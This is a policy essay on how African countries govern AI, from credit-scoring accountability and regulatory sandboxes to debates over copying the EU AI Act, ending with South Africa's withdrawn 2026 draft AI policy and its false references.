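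The credit bureau is even harder to hold responsible. The draft of the Credit Bureau Association's *Code of Conduct* (2021) would have required whoever was responsible for an automated decision to tell people about it, explain its logic and hear their representations. It would also have required bureaux to protect people in relation to the scores the bureaux generate. According to Plantinga and colleagues, the bureaux maintain in the approved code that they "do not provide decisions or even the basis for a decision on credit" under the affordability regulations, and do not discuss how automated decisions relate to profiling.

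The bureau calculated the score but says it decided nothing, and the bank that made the decision may not know how the bureau calculated it. The applicant has a right to a reason for the decision, and possibly to an account of the bank's logic, but nobody clearly has to explain the score, which mattered most to the outcome.

The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar gap in December 2023, when it held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A South African court could follow this European ruling when it interprets section 71, and Parliament could add Zambia's right to human intervention. Both would be examples of policy learning, the use of experience from existing laws and institutions to design new policy.

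Even these changes would leave some people unprotected. *SADC Parliamentary Forum discussion paper* (Razzano, Gillwald and colleagues, 2020) set out considerations for a model law on the digital economy, which the Parliamentary Forum of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc, was preparing. Drawing on that paper, the 2024 article notes that protections of this kind apply only to decisions and only to personal data. If a lender stopped advertising loans in a whole township because of anonymous repayment statistics, it would make no decision about any identifiable person. Residents could not invoke section 71, even though they might all find it harder to borrow, which is the kind of group harm Razzano describes.

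### Sandboxes and private partners

Many African AI strategies propose learning by experiment. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed, before full release. Several African countries already use sandboxes for financial technology, and Benin's AI strategy calls for a "controlled environment" for AI projects.

Plantinga and colleagues accept that officials can learn about a product through a sandbox but doubt that they learn much about its wider effects. A trial of a lending app with a thousand customers can show whether the app works, but not what happens to borrowers when every lender uses similar software. Sandboxes also bring regulators and companies into close and often private contact. Regulators may begin to see problems as the companies do, which is known as regulatory capture, and outsiders may never find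 out what the two sides agreed. Plantinga and colleagues propose involving a wider range of participants and setting rules on disclosure.

They have similar doubts about public-private partnerships, in which a company shares the cost and risk of a public project. The company often supplies technology it owns, under a confidential contract, in a country whose safeguards are weak or not yet in place. The government can then be tied to one supplier, as South Africa's grants agency was in 2017.

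Razzano's critique does not reject partnerships, which many governments need for money and skills. It cites the World Bank-financed Digital Malawi Project, whose website gives regular updates on bids and contracts. The public can also lodge grievances, and Malawi plans to train officials to manage technology contracts. If AI projects are going to depend on outside suppliers, this kind of training may be more useful than another set of ethical principles.

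### Weak enforcement, borrowed laws and newer models

The review's biggest limitation is that a law on paper does not show that anyone enforces it. The review acknowledges that it could not tell whether Rwanda had carried out its child online protection policy, and that official secrecy and a lack of administrative capacity often hinder access to information laws. Yet its case for building on existing institutions depends on those institutions being able to do the work. Giving responsibility for AI to a data protection authority that cannot handle its present complaints will not help unless the authority also gets more money and staff.

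But a new AI agency would face the same shortage and would have to compete for the same few specialists. The authors suggest that competition authorities may in some countries have more resources than data protection authorities, so governments should compare what their regulators can do before assigning them the work. The twelve-country review does not contain the evidence for such a comparison.

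Using a UNESCO text to organise a study that calls for local approaches also creates some tension. The authors partly acknowledge this, noting that the Recommendation gives states quite specific instructions, which can seem at odds with bottom-up policymaking, and they adjusted their categories as they read. The Recommendation also encourages sandboxes and proposes national commissions on AI ethics, which are among the things the authors distrust. Its categories did not prevent them from finding the Namibian conservancies, but a study that began with what communities and local officials do might have found more such examples.

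A more awkward problem is that some of this "existing African law" is itself imported. Rwanda's definition of profiling is almost identical to the GDPR definition that Novazi quotes, and it lists the same possible predictions in the same order. Zambia's right to human intervention closely follows the GDPR too. According to MISA, a media freedom organisation in southern Africa, most data protection laws in the SADC region drew on a model law from a project with the EU and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. That model law, published in ITU's *Establishment of Harmonized Policies for the ICT Market in the ACP*, has its own provision on purely automatic decisions.

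Anyone who objects to foreign rules because of their origin would therefore have to reject much of what the six authors recommend. Their argument works better as a claim about experience. Once officials, companies and courts have applied a borrowed rule for ten years, they know where it fails and can fix it, but they don't have that knowledge about a newly imported rule. This argument only applies to laws that people have used, and Rwanda's and Zambia's were about two years old when the review ended.

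General-purpose models, which can draft a contract or screen a job application without being built for either, raise a different problem. They came into wide use around the end of the period the authors studied. Existing law still covers many of their uses, and a bank that used a chatbot to refuse loans would have the same duties under section 71 as one that used a traditional credit score. But the bank may not know what data a foreign developer trained the model on, or exactly what changed in the latest version. It would struggle to explain the underlying logic to an applicant, and an African regulator may have no practical way of making the developer explain it.

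The six authors are open to dedicated AI laws once governments have worked out what their existing laws can do. This approach could be too slow for general-purpose models, because agencies are likely to sign contracts in the meantime. Governments could act sooner through procurement rules, by refusing to buy any system unless the supplier discloses enough for officials to give written reasons for the decisions they make with it.

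## The African debate on copying, adapting or replacing foreign rules

Few participants in the African debate respond to Razzano directly. Several legal scholars share the worry that foreign laws depend on institutions many African countries lack, but they appear to have reached it through their own research, so their agreement is little evidence of Razzano's influence. Razzano's clearest links to the debate are through co-authors. Alison Gillwald, who wrote with Razzano on contact tracing and the digital economy, now advises the South African government on its AI policy. Two other co-authors, Paul Plantinga and Michael Gastrow, have since helped to write a proposal on AI safety in Africa.

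Kristophina Shilongo, another co-author, has refined the argument about imported rules, warning that the biggest risk is making rules without the communities they should protect, and that borrowing is a smaller risk. A rule copied from Europe that South African grant recipients had a chance to change could serve them better than one drafted in Pretoria without consulting them. Consultation is also easier to check than where a rule came from. Much African data protection law has mixed origins, but it is usually possible to find out whom a government consulted.

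### Copying the European model

Kenya and Ethiopia have drafted AI bills that follow the risk-based approach of the EU AI Act. Two technology law scholars writing in Stuff question that choice. Many African countries have passed data protection laws but have either not set up a regulator or underfunded it, and the scholars expect AI laws to go unenforced too. They also argue that European rules suit mature digital markets, well-resourced regulators and consumers who know their rights. Razzano questions very similar premises.

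The scholars want African countries to have AI laws, and they do not think the European approach is wrong in itself. But first they want governments to find out how public services use AI, who controls the data and who suffers when a system fails. Until then, they suggest considering a moratorium on high-risk AI in fields such as healthcare.

The moratorium has the same weakness as the laws its proponents criticise, since somebody would have to enforce it. It could also do harm. Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI in screening for tuberculosis and cervical cancer, and a clinic without a specialist to read the results may have no alternative. Waiting has drawbacks too. Yilma and Wodajo (2025) argue in *Strategy as Governance* that African governments will be settling for less than their counterparts elsewhere if they stop at strategies.

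Ethiopia's bill shows that copying too little of a foreign law can be as bad as copying too much. Yilma and Wodajo report that the bill would define the regulatory powers of the Ethiopian AI Institute, a state body that already develops and sells AI products, drafts AI policy and helps law enforcement. The EU Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially. Ethiopia would copy the Act's risk categories but let its regulator keep selling AI products. Nigeria did something similar in 2019, when it put an agency that promoted information technology in charge of data protection.

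Kenya is a counterexample. In 2021 its High Court stopped the government from rolling out Huduma cards, part of a national biometric identity scheme, because officials had not first carried out a data protection impact assessment. That requirement comes from Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act and closely resembles one in the GDPR. The borrowed rule worked because a civil society group, the Katiba Institute, could bring the case and the court was willing to apply the rule to the state. In South Africa, Black Sash brought a similar case under the country's own public law.

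### Epistemic sovereignty

*Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* (Effoduh, 2026) examines the African Union's strategy and national initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria. Effoduh argues that governments bring foreign models into African settings with little change, and sees this as a bigger problem than weak enforcement because it preserves a colonial hierarchy in which outsiders decide what counts as knowledge. Effoduh proposes "epistemic sovereignty", under which African societies would draw on their own legal and philosophical traditions, including ubuntu, and make rule-makers accountable to communities.

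This explains why consultation on a foreign template may not be enough. If the template is built around risk levels, the consultation focuses on which category a system belongs in, rather than on why a company should profit from a village's data at all.

Ubuntu is hard to write into a rule because scholars still dispute what it means. An appeal to indigenous values also needs someone to speak for them, and a government could use such an appeal to dismiss a human rights complaint as foreign. Razzano is more cautious than Effoduh and keeps human rights and data protection law as the means of enforcement.

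### Adapting foreign rules and selling to Europe

Most people in this debate would adapt foreign rules. In *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026) report the views of Nigerian lawyers. They invited about 400 members of a WhatsApp group to answer an online questionnaire in 2024, received 27 responses, and then held a discussion with seven other lawyers. Participants had little confidence in Nigeria's institutions and preferred locally adapted rules to foreign ones adopted directly.

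The study had too few volunteers to show what Nigerian lawyers in general think, and it was not designed to. Adaptation is also easy to support in the abstract, but deciding which parts of a foreign law to keep is hard. The Ethiopian bill suggests that governments may drop the parts that constrain them.

African firms that sell to Europe have a more practical reason to want compatible rules. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) compares how the Act can affect organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. A credit score calculated in Johannesburg may fall under the Act if a European lender relies on it, whereas a fraud-detection tool that a bank uses only within Africa is less likely to be covered. Contracts extend the Act's influence further, because a European customer may demand test results, audit rights and proof of human oversight from a supplier that the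 Act does not clearly cover. A supplier that cannot provide them may lose the work.

Compatible local rules could save such a firm from keeping two sets of records. But this argument applies to exporters, not to public bodies such as South Africa's grants agency, and a company can satisfy a European contract without Parliament imposing the same duties on every business. Okoro and Radeljić themselves want proportionate requirements. They point out that much guidance on the Act assumes a firm already has a list of its AI systems and access to specialist lawyers, which a small supplier may not. They also find that the four countries' existing rules on data protection, finance and cybersecurity give firms a base to build on, which is consistent with Plantinga and colleagues' case for starting with existing law. The trade argument therefore supports using European definitions and record-keeping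 in sectors that export, but gives little reason to copy the whole Act.

### Home-grown strategies and foreign companies

Nigeria's national AI strategy of April 2025 promises locally developed AI and criticises "externally imposed models", but it also states that a Google corporate report guided it. Ugwumba points out in *Why 'Development' Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance* that the Google report recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", which would benefit Google's cloud business. Meta, Google and Microsoft helped create the workshop that developed the strategy, and Google committed $2.1 million to a fund supporting it.

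Ugwumba blames the idea of development. If a government treats AI mainly as a way to develop, its officials come to see AI suppliers as partners rather than as businesses they may have to regulate. Nigeria's strategy lists Google, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia as "Platform Enablers" and "Support Systems" and has no category for regulated companies. *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, the longer version of the argument in Just Security, adds that Zimbabwe wrote its 2026 strategy with UNESCO assistance funded by an American foundation, and that Rwanda developed its policy with Germany's development agency and the World Economic Forum.

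A strategy can therefore be African in name and still reflect the interests of the companies it should control. This is a serious problem for the view that local origin is enough, which Razzano does not hold.

Ugwumba probably blames the word "development" too much. Governments everywhere consult technology companies, and a ministry short of money might accept Google's help whatever words it used. The strategy is also not a law. Nigeria's data protection act still applies to foreign companies, according to the longer version, so the companies have not written the rules that bind them, at least so far.

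Ugwumba's proposed remedy is more convincing. She wants rules specific enough to show when a company has broken them, such as equal minimum pay for outsourced AI workers and local employees in equivalent jobs, or compulsory mental health care for content moderators. More than 140 Kenyans who labelled traumatic material for OpenAI through the contractor Sama developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and the African Union's strategy does not mention such workers. Some of the other suggestions carry risks. A requirement to store data inside the country could raise costs for local firms and make the data easier for a repressive government to seize.

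### Whether African policy neglects large-scale risks

AI safety researchers fault African governments for giving too little attention to harms from increasingly powerful systems. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with AI strategies and frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union. Every strategy put heavy emphasis on development. When governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They said little about AI concentrating power in a few states or companies, or about advanced systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare.

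The study measures what governments say, as its authors acknowledge. It rates the institutional detail of twelve of the thirteen national frameworks as "substantive", so that rating is of little use for telling a working plan from an ambitious document.

One objection is that AI safety is a luxury for governments that still lack clinics and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation and surveillance are already doing damage and that dependence on foreign technology is already growing. They add that large technology firms influence which issues governments treat as urgent. Their reply is strong for harms that are already visible but weaker for the largest risks, because they accept that no national parliament can govern those alone. A health ministry could reasonably ask what its share of the work would be.

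Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that only 26.8 per cent of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. They propose a shared African AI Safety Institute, an annual African Union forum and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. Safety institutes are an imported idea, since Britain, the United States and Japan set up theirs first. But foreign institutes have little reason to test how AI models behave in Oromo or Igbo, so an African one would meet a local need.

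A new institute can fit with the criticism of AI exceptionalism that Razzano and five co-authors made in 2024, though it might seem to be an example of it. Plantinga and Gastrow worked on both papers. Existing regulators can oversee a bank's credit scoring, but testing the most powerful models takes skills that few countries could afford alone.

### South Africa's draft policy and its false references

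South Africa tested several of these arguments in 2026. The cabinet approved a draft AI policy in March, and the government published it on 10 April for two months of public comment. On 25 April the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were to sources that did not exist. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft the next day, saying the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the document, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that the department could rework the policy, as SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported.

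Officials explained themselves to Parliament on 26 May. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that two officials, by then suspended, had used ChatGPT to edit the draft without telling anyone. Director-general Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani traced the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish, but would not confirm that the false ones came from it. In September, Malatsi said that the minister's office had given robust feedback since the first draft (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). The same month he admitted, in the words of Whitehead's (2026) headline, that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography".

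If the Chilean explanation is right, the false references were imported from Chile. Copying real references from Chile, however, would have done little damage. The failure was that nobody checked the false ones, and such failures are not unique to African governments. In Currency's *SA's AI policy needs a reboot*, Dirk Brand, who has published research on responsible AI in government, compared it to lawyers in other countries citing court cases that a chatbot had invented.

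Malatsi gave better evidence about state capacity when MPs asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field. "The truth of the matter is we don't," he replied. The minister had appointed a panel of seven unpaid outside experts, including Gillwald, to review the policy, while the department is still responsible for writing it.

### What the draft borrowed

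The draft's false references do not affect its proposals, which provide the evidence about foreign borrowing. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) named American, OECD and UNESCO texts as benchmarks and quoted the OECD's statement of human-centred values at length. The department planned to regulate "unacceptable" risks first, then high, medium and low ones, much as the EU does. It argued that aligning with global standards could attract investment, but could also limit the country's freedom to regulate and leave gaps where those standards ignored local needs. It then recommended combining this option with three others, depending on the sector, which left the choice open.

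The draft proposed an insurance fund for people harmed by AI, modelled on South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which compensates crash victims and has struggled for years to pay its claims. This was one of the draft's more local ideas, but also one of its riskiest, because the state might be unable to run such a fund.

Razzano and OpenUp do not appear to have commented publicly on the draft, so any claim about Razzano's view of it is an inference. The draft would have let people challenge AI decisions and required explainable systems for high-risk uses, which could help a grant applicant wrongly rejected by a database. But much of this protection depended on institutions that did not exist and had no funding. The draft scheduled the final policy for the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before the draft appeared.

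The record is mixed by Shilongo's test. The department based the draft on 32 submissions about an earlier framework and on talks within government. It also said it had consulted civil society and grassroots movements, but didn't show what their input had changed.

### Whether South Africa needs new regulators

Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (February 2026) reported that the government had chosen to work through existing regulators, sector by sector, instead of creating a single AI regulator. The published draft kept roles for those regulators and planned separate sector strategies, but it also proposed seven new bodies: a national commission, an ethics board, a regulatory authority, an ombudsperson, the insurance fund, a safety institute and a centre that would use AI to monitor public services.

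The advocacy group Free SA objected that these bodies would duplicate existing ones and burden start-ups and small businesses. ChannelWise's *Free SA highlights the dangers of overregulating AI* reports that the group also warned that the monitoring centre could expand state surveillance, and that broad requirements for audits, certification and explanations would slow innovation. The law firm Werksmans also expected overlap, turf disputes and diluted accountability. Michalsons' *South African AI policy guidance and overview* accepts such concerns as valid but replies that somebody has to be accountable for carrying out the policy.

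Free SA's objection to the number of bodies is persuasive, because a department that says it lacks the capability to lead AI policy would struggle to staff seven. Free SA's objection to explanation requirements is weaker, because a person refused a loan or a grant can hardly contest the decision without an explanation.

The Constitution offers a way to keep strong duties without a large new bureaucracy. Under the draft, AI must not violate many constitutional rights, including equality, privacy, social security and just administrative action. Courts can already enforce these rights, but litigation is slow, and a broad right does not specify which records an agency must keep. Parliament could add a precise duty to the existing right to written reasons, such as human review of any grant refusal made by software. That duty would apply to the state and its contractors but not to most small firms.

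Any new duties for companies would also have to bind foreign ones. The allAfrica commentary *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight* notes that the draft did not address jurisdiction over global technology corporations, although Google and Meta are already contesting whether South African law applies to them. If they succeed, local firms could bear costs that their largest competitors avoid.

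The revised draft was due for public comment in January 2027. By late October, it was due before the cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). In November, officials told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft, and MPs began to consider a dedicated AI act (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). President Cyril Ramaphosa has promised a national AI action plan within 90 days (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days*), so the plan could appear before the policy it is meant to implement. On this timetable, grant recipients and small firms will be able to comment formally only after officials, experts and ministers have settled on a text.
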